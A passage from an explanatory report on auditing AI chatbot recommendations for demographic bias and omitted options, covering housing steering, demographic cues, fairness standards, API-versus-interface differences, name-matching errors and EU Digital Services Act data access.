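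Missing answers weaken this result somewhat. Luna's replies were unreadable 4.7% of the time with no name and 2.4% of the time with a Black-sounding name. Under the most extreme assumptions about what the unreadable replies contained, the effect of a Black-sounding name could be anywhere from −$120 to +$140.

Lo then looked up the census area of every recommended flat, which allows a closer comparison with the steering studies. For each of the three cues, Lo compared seven features of these areas, such as household income and the share of Black residents, across five combinations of model and method. None of the 105 comparisons showed an effect after correction. The closest was again Claude's response to a voucher, where the share of non-white residents in the recommended areas was 2.15 points higher.

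This result needs more caution than the one for rent, because the flats came from an unusually rich and white part of the market, and a model can't steer people towards neighbourhoods that barely appear in the list. The recommended areas had a median household income of about $158,000 and were 38% non-white, compared with $82,000 and 76% for the typical New York census area.

### Why an open question leaves more room for stereotypes

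When a buyer asks where to live, the model has to interpret what a good area means for that person. "A strong sense of safety and community" is not a data field, and a model trained on decades of text about segregated cities may associate those words with different neighbourhoods for a Black family than for a white one. A model has much less to interpret when it is given 120 flats with rents and commuting times and the renter says that rent matters most. Lo's models saw the addresses, so they could have favoured certain areas, but they did not have to work out which areas to consider.

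One of Samad and colleagues' results supports this explanation. Outside Houston, the models mostly did not steer buyers by race when the buyers asked for a particular budget and commute, even though the models could name any zip code. The South Side result came from the family that asked for safety and community.

The two sets of studies also differ in how they conveyed race. Samad and colleagues stated the buyer's race outright, while Lo used names, which a model may overlook or associate with class as well as race. Lo's models are also newer, and their developers may have reduced the problem. Lo acknowledges that the study doesn't show that fixing the list removes steering, and proposes an experiment to test whether it does. The same renters would ask the same models three kinds of question, one with a fixed list of flats, one where the model searches for flats itself, and one where it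 can suggest any neighbourhood. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* uses a design that could serve as a fourth condition, in which a Black or white person asks for five neighbourhoods from a fixed list of names. The model can't leave areas off the initial list but must still judge which ones suit the person.

The explanation matters for products that both search and rank. Suppose a Black renter asks for a safe area in Chicago, and the chatbot searches for flats only on the South Side. It could then rank those flats fairly, and an audit of the ranking would find nothing wrong, even though the renter would never see a cheaper flat on the North Side. If Lo's hypothesis is right, developers could reduce this risk by having ordinary code retrieve every flat that meets the stated limits before passing them to the model.

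### When the list ought to change

Some changes to a profile should change the list. For example, when the renters in Lo's audit prioritized rent over commuting time, Luna's picks became $646 a month cheaper and Claude's became $688 cheaper. This difference wouldn't count as discrimination, because the renters asked for lower rent.

FaiRLLM's similarity scores can't distinguish a change that reflects a user's needs from one that reflects a stereotype, since both replace items on the list. An auditor can tell them apart more easily by changing the need and the identity separately. A renter who cares most about rent should be offered cheaper flats, and changing only the renter's name should not alter the list.

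Changing the renter's need also checks whether the audit works. If Luna had given everyone the same five flats, it would have passed every identity test, but only because it didn't respond to the renter's details. Its picks moved by hundreds of dollars when the priority changed and by about $8 when the name suggested a Black renter, so the small effect of the name can't be due to Luna never responding to the prompt.

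## When does a difference between profiles count as unfair treatment?

Suppose a chatbot recommends different running shoes to a man and a woman who make the same request. The difference may be due to chance, or to the words that signalled the user's gender rather than gender itself. It may also be a sensible response to different needs. An auditor has to address each of these possibilities before calling the difference unfair.

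### A gap that disappears on the second run

In this invented example, an auditor makes each request twice:

| Request | Brands recommended |
|---|---|
| Man, first run | Brooks, Asics, Nike, Hoka, Saucony |
| Woman, first run | Brooks, Asics, Hoka, On, New Balance |
| Man, second run | Brooks, Asics, Nike, On, Altra |
| Woman, second run | Brooks, Hoka, New Balance, Nike, Saucony |

Changing the gender made no more difference to the chatbot's recommendations than asking again. In the first runs, it offered Nike and Saucony to the man and On to the woman, and in the second runs it did the reverse. The man's two lists have a Jaccard overlap of 0.43, as do the woman's, and the four pairings of a man's list with a woman's average 0.44.

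The size of this noise floor depends on the model and the question, so an auditor can't use one from another study. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time on average, ranging from 2.2% on whether to move a patient to intensive care to 17.9% on whether to advise caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

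A gap no bigger than the noise floor doesn't prove that a model is fair, however. Suppose a chatbot recommends a brand to men with probability p and to women with probability q. Two answers to men disagree about the brand with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to women with probability 2q(1 − q). For one answer to a man and one to a woman, the probability is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average of the two rerun rates + (p − q)²

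Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a difference between groups raises the disagreement rate only by the square of that difference. If men see the brand 40% of the time and women 60%, reruns of the same profile disagree 48% of the time and mixed pairs (one man and one woman) disagree 52% of the time, so a gap of 20 percentage points adds only four. With 200 mixed pairs, the standard error of the disagreement rate is about 3.5 points, so an auditor could easily miss the increase. Comparing 40% with 60% directly, using the same 400 answers, gives a gap of about four standard errors.

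Overlap between lists has the same weakness. On average, a man's list and a woman's list share fewer names than two reruns of the same profile do, but the shortfall is only half the sum of the squared gaps between how often each brand appears for men and for women. If ten brands each had a gap of ten percentage points, the lists would share 0.05 fewer names. Auditors should therefore also compare how often each brand appears for each group, and correct for the number of brands they test. In the shoe example, New Balance appeared in both of the woman's lists and neither of the man's. With two runs each, that could easily be luck, but the same pattern across fifty runs each would be strong evidence of a difference between the profiles.

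Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied several of these safeguards to medical advice. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, changing only the patient's race and sex or a name that suggested them. They compared each patient with a White man who had the same case. Where the service allowed it, they also used the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random draws, for both patients. They used several names per group so that the effect of one unusual name wouldn't be mistaken for a group effect.

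None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 comparisons ruled out a gap of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale. The choice of model mattered far more, with the White man getting the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration.

The study's evidence on opioids is weaker. An earlier part, with four small models, couldn't exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. Some of the tests also used only six cases. The significance test tries every combination of reversing or keeping the sign of each case's result. Six cases allow only 64 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. That isn't significant after correcting for comparisons across seven patient groups, and rerunning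 each case more times can't lower it.

### Different signals for the same group

An auditor can tell a model that the user is Black, use a name that is common among Black Americans, or write the request in African American English. Two studies from January 2026 tested whether the choice of method matters.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used four cues to the user's race or gender: names, dialect, earlier conversations with people from the group, and a stated identity. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking whether to see a doctor, what salary to request and whether something that had happened to the user was illegal. The right answer never depended on race or gender.

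For each question, they measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave with no cue. They then correlated these changes across questions. The results for race were:

| Changes compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, name and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
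| Black and White users, same type of cue | 0.98 |

In the last row, a name common among Black Americans and one common among White Americans changed the answers in nearly the same way, so most of the change must have come from adding a name at all. Testing a sham cue, meaning an irrelevant label such as "left-handed", would help separate this from an effect of race. Bellibatlu and colleagues include one in their published method.

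The direction of the gap between Black and White users also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of gender. An auditor using a single cue would have found a different direction from most cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

The result shows that an auditor can't establish which group a model favours by testing only one cue. It doesn't show that large biases routinely reverse, because the gaps for names and earlier conversations were mostly close to zero, and with so many prompts even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

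One reason for the inconsistency is that models often don't recognize a user's identity from indirect cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a stated identity, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a name and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. Lo's housing audit found almost no effect of names. If the models in that audit also failed to infer race from most names, the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a renter whose race they knew.

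A model can also respond to a cue without identifying the group. OLMo 2 never identified a user writing in African American English as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of any model. Dialect changes the grammar and formality of the whole request, and the model may have responded to those changes.

The other study, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), covered more models and tasks but not dialect. It tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families with names, stated identities and earlier conversations. The names and identities appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the background instructions a developer gives the model. The conversations came from real people or from a language model. The study collected about 10.5 million answers on tasks that included medical and legal advice, judging personal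 disputes and writing about politics.

Each cue was tested for significant differences between groups in 24 cases, one for each combination of eight tasks and three attributes (age, gender and race). A name in the system prompt produced significant differences in one case, real conversations in nine and an identity stated in the user's message in 20. Another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of the nine cases for real conversations.

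The two studies agree that stating an identity usually has more effect than implying it with a name, and that no single cue can represent a group. They seem to disagree about how similar the cues are, because Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between them. Most of this disagreement probably arises because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes a cue caused. If a model almost always tells people with chest pain to see a doctor and almost never tells people with a paper cut to, its answers under any two cues will correlate strongly, even if the small changes those cues cause are unrelated.

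The studies share a source of questions, so they are not fully independent. They mainly used questions with yes-or-no or numeric answers, so they don't show how much the choice of cue matters for a list of products or flats.

Weeber and colleagues warn that tests with stated identities may overestimate the differences people experience, because users seldom state their race before asking for advice. This is a good reason to include more natural cues. But tests with stated identities still show how a model responds when it has that information, which could matter if a chatbot stores personal details from one conversation and uses them in the next. An auditor can report the results for stated identities and natural cues separately.

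### What should be equal?

Even a real difference between profiles may not be unfair. The strictest standard is that a user's identity should change nothing. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies this standard to probabilities, so that a model's recommendations, supporting information and tone should be equally likely whatever the prompt says about the user's demographic group. This avoids treating random variation as discrimination, but a model that met the standard would also ignore differences that matter.

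Weeber and colleagues give the example of extreme tiredness and nausea, which may not be an emergency for most men but are symptoms of a heart attack in many women, so identical advice could leave a woman without treatment. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when to distinguish between groups, and found that existing methods for reducing bias can backfire. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but answer an easier question instead.

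*A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (2024) points out that measures such as SNSR and SNSV also depend on the list chosen as a reference. Liu and colleagues' housing results suggest that a neutral list may in practice be a list for a White user. Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 guessed that nearly all users were White when Tonneau and colleagues gave them no cue, while GPT-5.2 usually answered that it didn't know.

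Auditors could instead compare the quality of the lists, or how well each list fits what the person asked for. These standards can give different verdicts:

| Standard | Where it works well | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lists | Identity has no bearing on the request | Treats helpful adaptation as unfair |
| Equal quality | Price, safety or another shared measure captures what matters | Accepts segregation if the options are equally good |
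| Equal fit to preferences | The person has said what they want | Misses needs the person didn't mention |

Recommendations of equal quality can still be unfair. If a chatbot sent Black and White families to equally good flats in different parts of Chicago, it would still be steering them by race. Equal quality is a much more reasonable standard for a moisturiser, where the only thing at stake is how well it works.

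Equal fit is the most useful standard when an auditor knows what people like. Deldjoo and Di Noia's film test, for example, accepts a changed list if it contains as many of the person's favourites as before. But those favourites may reflect what earlier recommender systems showed the person, so a list that scores well can still repeat an old stereotype. The standard is also less useful for a request such as "where should I live?", which gives the model few preferences to satisfy.

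Reducing differences between groups sometimes also makes recommendations fit users' preferences better. *FAIDER* (2026) adjusts how a model selects each item so that identity has less influence. One version reduced the measured differences between identities by 20% to 45% compared with an earlier method that repaired the prompt. In some tests, though not all, it also found slightly more of the items people had liked than the unmodified model did. The paper concludes that the model had been choosing stereotypical items that the users didn't want.

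### What a housing voucher should change

A housing voucher tests these standards better than a name does, because it can affect which flats suit the renter. For example, it may cover only flats below a certain rent. New York City also bans housing discrimination based on a lawful source of income, so a voucher shouldn't lead to worse service.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a one-bedroom flat at $2,600 with a 30-minute commute to a renter who doesn't mention a voucher. When the renter mentions one, the chatbot could replace that flat with any of these:

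| New flat | Change | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500, 28 minutes | Cheaper and closer | Better service |
| $2,300, 36 minutes | Cheaper but further away | Adaptation if the voucher has a limit of, say, $2,400 |
| $2,700, 38 minutes | More expensive and further away | Worse service |

Lo planned to separate adaptation from worse service by using the Pareto frontier, the set of suitable flats that no other suitable flat strictly dominates. A shift towards the frontier counts as adaptation and a shift away as worse service. This rule correctly identifies the third flat as a bad replacement.

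An auditor can't use the rule to classify a move from one point on the frontier to another. A chatbot could send every voucher holder to the cheapest and most remote undominated flats, including people whose vouchers would cover something closer, without breaking the rule. To judge such a move, the auditor also needs to know the voucher's limit and what the renter said about commuting.

Lo's one significant identity result, that Claude's picks were $27.60 a month cheaper for voucher holders, is a move of this kind. Those picks were also about 13 seconds further from work. The share of dominated picks hardly changed (−0.4 percentage points, p = 0.72), so there is no sign of movement towards the frontier or away from it. Lo describes the result as consistent with adaptation, which seems right, since almost any renter would travel 13 seconds longer to save $27.60 a month. The picks were also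 in areas where the median household income was $5,937 lower. That difference wasn't significant after correction, but a follow-up study should check it, because recommending cheaper flats could also steer voucher holders into poorer areas.

If mentioning a voucher gets someone a flat that is both cheaper and closer, as in the first row of the table, the renter without a voucher has grounds for complaint rather than the voucher holder, because that renter should have been offered the same flat.

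### The same list from a different internal state

All these tests compare what models write. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, argue that this isn't enough, because a model could process two users very differently and still give them the same list. Their benchmark, FairGap (August 2026), covers six open models, three subjects (films, books and games) and three attributes (gender, age and race). The prompts in each pair describe the same tastes and differ in one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" versus "The user is a man".

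FairGap measures the output shift as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two lists. To measure the internal shift, it uses the model's hidden representations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads a prompt. If h_a and h_b are the representations of the two prompts at the same layer, the shift is

1 − (h_a · h_b) / (|h_a| × |h_b|)

The difference between the two representations is zero when they point in the same direction. FairGap averages this difference over four layers, giving more weight to those where a simple classifier can best tell the groups apart.

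The lists often changed a lot, with average output shifts of 0.41 to 0.84 across the nine combinations of subject and attribute. But users with a large internal shift were only slightly more likely to have a large output shift, with average correlations of 0.04 to 0.22. Some users got similar lists despite a comparatively large internal shift, which Lu and colleagues call silent internal bias.

They then tried to remove the internal difference. They found the direction in which the representations of women and men differed most on average, and deleted it from five layers. In one test on films, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's internal shift fell by a factor of eight, but its output shift rose from 0.36 to 0.76. The output shift also rose in the other two tests. This is good evidence that making a model's representations more alike doesn't guarantee more equal recommendations. It doesn't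 show that hidden gender bias caused the change, because deleting any direction might disrupt the model. Deleting a random direction would have been a useful control.

The size of these effects is uncertain for several reasons. FairGap always takes the model's most likely next word, which removes most random variation. But Lu and colleagues report no sham cue, so their output shifts may partly reflect sensitivity to any change in wording. Describing people as 25 and 55 years old, instead of in their 20s and 50s, lowered Llama's output shift for age from 0.62 to 0.47. The printed formula for rank-biased overlap gives two identical lists of ten an output shift of 0.35, but the paper reports average shifts as low as 0.07, so the calculation must have differed from the formula.

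The internal measure is even less stable. For gender, Llama's internal shift was almost 900 times as large when the researchers measured it at the words stating the user's gender as when they averaged it over the whole prompt. Its correlation with output shift went from −0.24 to +0.18.

The group with silent internal bias is also partly a product of the method. FairGap sorts users into four groups by whether each shift is high or low and rejects any cut-off that would leave a group empty, so it always finds some users with a high internal shift and a low output shift. When Lu and colleagues instead split both shifts at the median for one model, 23.4% of users fell into this group, compared with the 25% expected if the two shifts were unrelated.

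### Does a hidden difference harm anyone?

A model has to represent "woman" and "man" differently to understand prompts containing those words. If a woman and a man get the same list with the same explanation, neither loses an option because of that difference. Similarly, an estate agent who notices a buyer's race but shows every buyer the same homes and gives them the same information hasn't steered anyone.

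The best argument for measuring internal differences is that they might give early warning of unequal recommendations. A model that treats two users alike for one request could treat them differently when the wording changes or the list gets longer. Auditors could test this by finding users with a high internal shift but a stable list, then checking whether their lists diverge more than other users' under new wordings. Lu and colleagues didn't run this test, and the weak correlations they found suggest that internal shift would be a poor predictor. Until someone shows that internal differences predict worse recommendations, they are a reason to run more tests, not evidence of unfair treatment.

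Comparing only the names on two lists can miss a more immediate harm in how the answer describes each option. A chatbot could recommend the same five neighbourhoods to two families, but praise the schools in one area to the first family and warn the second about crime there. The lists would have a Jaccard overlap of 1, but the families could still end up in different places. Human estate agents steered buyers with such selective comments.

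## How far can the audits themselves be trusted?

Most audits so far have questioned models through an API, which providers sell to developers, whereas shoppers use a website or an app. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested whether an API gives the same results as the consumer interface.

### The same question through two doors

The study collected 2,528 requests for buying advice from public records of chatbot conversations and used 117 short ones about physical products, typically eight words long. Each question was put three times to ChatGPT's and Gemini's consumer interfaces, to the matching APIs, and to Google Search, which shows an AI Overview above some of its results. Each ChatGPT and Gemini session used a Dutch internet address and a fresh browser with no login or history. The software sent the same question to the API as soon as the interface answered, usually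 within a fifth of a second. Of 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced an answer, and nearly all the failures were Google searches without a usable Overview.

The interface and the API mostly cited different sites. These are the average Jaccard overlaps between the sites that two answers displayed:

| Two answers to the same question | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the interface | 26.0% | 29.8% |
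| Both from the API | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| One from each | 12.0% | 14.8% |

The interface and the API overlapped by 12%, while two runs of the same interface overlapped by about twice as much, even though they were typically hours apart. Variation between runs therefore doesn't fully explain the low overlap. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of the Gemini pairs, the interface and the API had no site in common.

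The APIs and interfaces also differed in the kinds of site they cited. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than its interface did, and review sites such as TechRadar less often. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its interface to cite YouTube.

ChatGPT's interface and its API may still find similar pages but cite different ones. A typical search through the API returned pages from about 13 sites, and the answer cited fewer than three of them. If two answers each cited three sites at random from the same 13, their overlap would average only about 15%.

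The study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doesn't show that API and consumer answers recommend different products. The team extracted products only from the consumer answers, although its conclusion mentions differences in recommendations across all five conditions. Two answers can cite different reviews and still recommend the same phone, and the products matter more than the citations for studying omissions. The team already has the API answers, so it could extract the products from those too.

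The model may also differ between the API and the logged-out ChatGPT page, which doesn't show which model is answering. When the researchers asked, ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Luna, the model they had chosen for the API, but they couldn't verify the answer.

### One pick or several options

An audit that only lists the products a chatbot names doesn't measure how firmly the chatbot recommends them. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, with phrases such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73% of answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

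A language model assigned these labels. They matched human annotators' labels fairly well on a sample, and labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 79% and 7%. People who see one confident pick may be less inclined to ask what else is available, but the study didn't test how people reacted.

Most answers also included a question for the shopper, such as how much they wanted to spend (82% for ChatGPT, 94% for Gemini and 97% for AI Overviews). Most audits stop after the first answer, so they can't show whether a missing product would have appeared once the shopper replied.

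### The case for using an API anyway

An API lets an auditor choose the exact model, fix its settings and record both, so that others can repeat the test. Experiments such as Lo's, which gave a model the same 120 flats and changed one sentence of the request, need that control. ChatGPT's API also lists both the pages that a search returned and those the answer cited, which helps an auditor work out at which stage a product was left out.

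APIs are not always more consistent than interfaces, though. Two answers from ChatGPT's API shared more sites than two from its interface, but fewer exact pages (13.3% against 18.1%).

API settings can also cause problems that shoppers never encounter. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* limited every answer to 1,024 tokens. In February, 136 of GPT-5.2's 1,250 answers came back empty, for undetermined reasons. The paper's first version counted them as answers, and software that sorted answers by topic grouped the blanks into three supposedly emerging product categories. In September none came back empty, but 126 reached the limit, so some may have been cut off in the middle of a list, making brands that would have come next look like omissions.

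API results are good evidence of how a model treats the options in its prompt, but weaker evidence of which options shoppers never see. Pitenin's census of Bali used only APIs, so the share of venues missing from the consumer apps could be higher or lower than the census found.

### When two names mean one phone

An auditor has to turn each answer into a list of names before comparing them. In Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' data, the products in two answers to the same question had an average overlap score of 0.421 for AI Overviews, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.178 for ChatGPT. For lists of equal length, about 59%, 45% and 30% of the names recurred, respectively. Two ChatGPT answers differed from each other about as much as a ChatGPT answer differed from an AI Overview.

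Different spellings of the same product can make these overlaps much too low. Suppose two lists of five phones have three in common, an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. If one of those three is spelled differently on each list, the software counts two shared names out of eight, and the overlap falls to 0.25, the same as if one list had named a different phone.

Variation in how chatbots write product names also makes them harder to compare. A chatbot that sometimes writes the full name and sometimes a short one will look less consistent than one that always uses the same form. Counting brands instead of products would avoid much of the problem, but it would treat a cheap Samsung and an expensive one as the same recommendation.

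### The firm that seemed to be everywhere

Software can also find names that aren't there. The first version of *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* counted words such as "they" as mentions of the consulting firm EY, so it found EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers instead of 437.

Only 750 of the answers were about consulting. The first count therefore put EY in at least 2,162 answers about other industries, such as payments and online shopping. Counting each brand's mentions by industry would have exposed the mistake.

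The error changed the paper's conclusions. EY had been the leading consulting brand, with an average inclusion rate of 96% on consulting questions. The correction reduced this to 59% and moved EY to sixth out of ten, with Deloitte first. It also removed about a quarter of all recorded brand mentions. Better name matching raised the three systems' agreement on the top brand by roughly nine percentage points.

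The new software still makes mistakes. It doesn't count the tax company H&R Block as a mention of the payments company Block, unless the answer puts "Block" in bold, because the formatting marks hide the word before it. It also failed on 14 of 20 sentences designed to test its limits. Such errors seem rare in real answers, since two language models checked 300 matches and accepted all of them. However, the revised paper still lists a human check of 78 items as pending.

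### Errors that create a pattern

Matching errors are harder to notice when they affect one group more than another. In Pitenin's preliminary analysis, venues in Foursquare's open dataset were more likely to appear in answers (odds ratio 1.70), but the matching software was worse at recognising venues that were not on Foursquare. After Pitenin repaired the software, there was no detectable association in the final analysis (odds ratio 0.84, 95% interval 0.63 to 1.13).

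To see how this can happen, suppose that chatbots recommend 20% of venues whether or not Foursquare lists them. The software recognises 90% of the recommended venues that are on Foursquare, but only 60% of the others. The auditor would then record 18% of listed venues and 12% of unlisted ones as recommended, which gives an odds ratio of

(0.18 / 0.82) / (0.12 / 0.88) ≈ 1.6

The chatbots treated both groups equally, and collecting more answers would only make the false result look more certain.

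Another false pattern came from how Pitenin had built the census. Venues with opening hours in the data seemed much less likely to appear in answers (an odds ratio of 0.54), and the result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But Pitenin had added 70 venues because chatbots named them, and had not requested their opening hours. The group without hours therefore included 70 venues that chatbots were already known to mention.

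Some recommendations are too vague to judge. Hallak and colleagues checked 3,129 car recommendations against explicit requests for a type of transmission or four-wheel drive. They confirmed that 356 met the request and 34 didn't. Many of the rest didn't identify the exact version of the car, or the researchers lacked evidence about it. The 34 failures are 1.1% of all the recommendations but 8.7% of the 390 the researchers could judge. Neither figure is a good estimate of the failure rate, because those 390 weren't a random sample.

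These checks would catch most of the errors above:

| Check | Example of what it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Count each brand's mentions by topic | EY in answers about online shopping |
| Read a random sample of matches | The verb "implement" counted as the firm Implement Consulting |
| Read whole answers for names the software missed | Amazon's cloud service written only as "AWS" |
| Compare the miss rate between groups | Poorer recognition of venues that were not on Foursquare |
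| Record how each option entered the data | The 70 venues without opening hours |
| Count empty and cut-off answers separately | The three product categories made of blank answers |
| Extract names in the same way from every condition | Hallak and colleagues' apparent gain for laptops, which nearly vanished when they used only answers their software could read |

An auditor should also decide in advance exactly what counts as passing. Pitenin's plan required at least 95% accuracy but didn't say whether this applied to names or whole answers. To check the results, a second language model labelled a sample of 95 answers without seeing the first model's work, and a person settled the 40 disagreements (one answer later dropped out of the check). Judged against these labels, 97.6% of the names the software extracted were correct, and it found 99.1% of the names it should have. But it got every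 name right in only 84.0% of answers, or 91.5% after Pitenin fixed some recurring errors. Pitenin reports both results, which meet the 95% requirement for names but not for whole answers.

### Who sells what

Several authors work for companies that sell brands help with AI answers, and they disclose different safeguards.

Norly, Pitenin's employer, paid for the Bali study, but Pitenin published the analysis plan in advance, froze the data before running the models, and documented later changes. Norly's marketing is allowed to quote only effect sizes that appear in the paper. The Foursquare result is also reassuring, because Pitenin had designed part of the study to find an effect and reported none. Pitenin still departed from the plan, leaving three of its hypotheses untested and replacing a statistical model that wouldn't run.

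Jack and colleagues, who work at the company Unusual, had two language models read each answer and checked their results on hand-picked brands. These steps protect against some measurement errors, but they don't stop a company from choosing questions or emphasising results that help its business.

Żatuchin discloses the link to Rankfor.AI and its product based on the Dice Roll Method. The main safeguard is a detailed public record of corrections, including the withdrawal of results that came from synthetic data. This record makes the current figures easier to trust, but it also shows how many errors the first versions contained. The revised brand study rechecked 157 quantities from its original tables, of which 12 reversed and 13 changed in some other way. None of its five original hypotheses survived.

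SparkToro and Gumshoe's study of repeated lists had two main safeguards. Fishkin disclosed Gumshoe's interest, and volunteers and SparkToro's staff, not Gumshoe, collected and cleaned the answers.

These companies don't all benefit from the same results. A finding that lists change at random hurts companies that sell one-off visibility checks and helps those that sell repeated tracking. But all of them gain when brands believe that chatbots leave them out and that paying can fix it. The academic evidence that chatbots leave brands out is much stronger than the evidence that brands can pay to fix it.

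| Finding | Commercial evidence | Academic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lists change when someone repeats a question | SparkToro and Gumshoe | Strong: Busch-Geertsema and colleagues; Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues |
| Many options never appear | Pitenin; Jack and colleagues | Good: Chen and colleagues for restaurants; Malthouse and colleagues for brands |
| Rewording changes a list more than rerunning it | Jack and colleagues; Pitenin | Limited |
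| Websites and reviews help a venue to appear | Pitenin | Weak: Chen and colleagues found slightly higher invisibility in neighbourhoods with fewer reviews |
| Recommendations lead people to search for a brand | Iannelli and Ai | None among the studies here |

Pitenin's data add to the support that Jack and colleagues' study gives the third row. Pitenin reran all six versions of each restaurant request, so reruns can be compared with rewordings. For Perplexity, the overlap was 0.40 when the wording stayed the same and 0.19 when it changed. For Gemini it fell from 0.45 to 0.30, but for Claude it fell by only 0.01. The versions were short stories about a traveller, so they may have differed in more than style, and the data come from a second company rather than an academic replication.

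The fourth row matters most to a restaurant owner deciding whether to spend money. An independent team could take restaurants without websites, build sites for a random half and compare how often chatbots recommend each half over the following months. Pitenin has released the questions, the collection code and a method for building a census, which would make such a trial easier.

### What European law may open up

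Outside auditors can't see which options ChatGPT recommends to its actual users, or how often. European law may give some researchers access to this information. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, which makes it subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms.

The designation applies to search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI had declared far more, according to the headline of PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues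 note that these risks include risks to online shoppers. Google Search, which includes AI Overviews, has had the same status since 2023.

Article 37 of the Act requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal obligations, such as assessing risks properly. That is different from counting the restaurants a chatbot leaves out, so a chatbot could pass even if it never recommended most of the restaurants in a town. The company must publish the audit report, but the first one for ChatGPT may not appear until 2028.

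Article 40 is more useful for studying omissions because it lets approved researchers obtain data that a company doesn't publish, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They apply through a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. Somebody doing the research for Norly or Rankfor.AI would not qualify. The company holding the data can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or make the service less secure.

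A good first request would be for the number of times ChatGPT recommended each product in the EU over a month, along with the full list of products in its shopping feeds. Researchers could then calculate what share of those products ChatGPT never recommended to real users, without guessing which questions people ask or reading anyone's conversations. They couldn't tell whether the missing products were any good, and they would need a separate list for products outside the feeds.

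The Act also gives researchers access to data publicly accessible on a service's interface. This is easy to apply to public posts on a social network but harder with a chatbot, where most conversations are private. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising ChatGPT. One open question for shopping research is whether leaving out suitable products counts as a systemic risk. If regulators decide that it doesn't, Article 40 gives researchers no right to the data.
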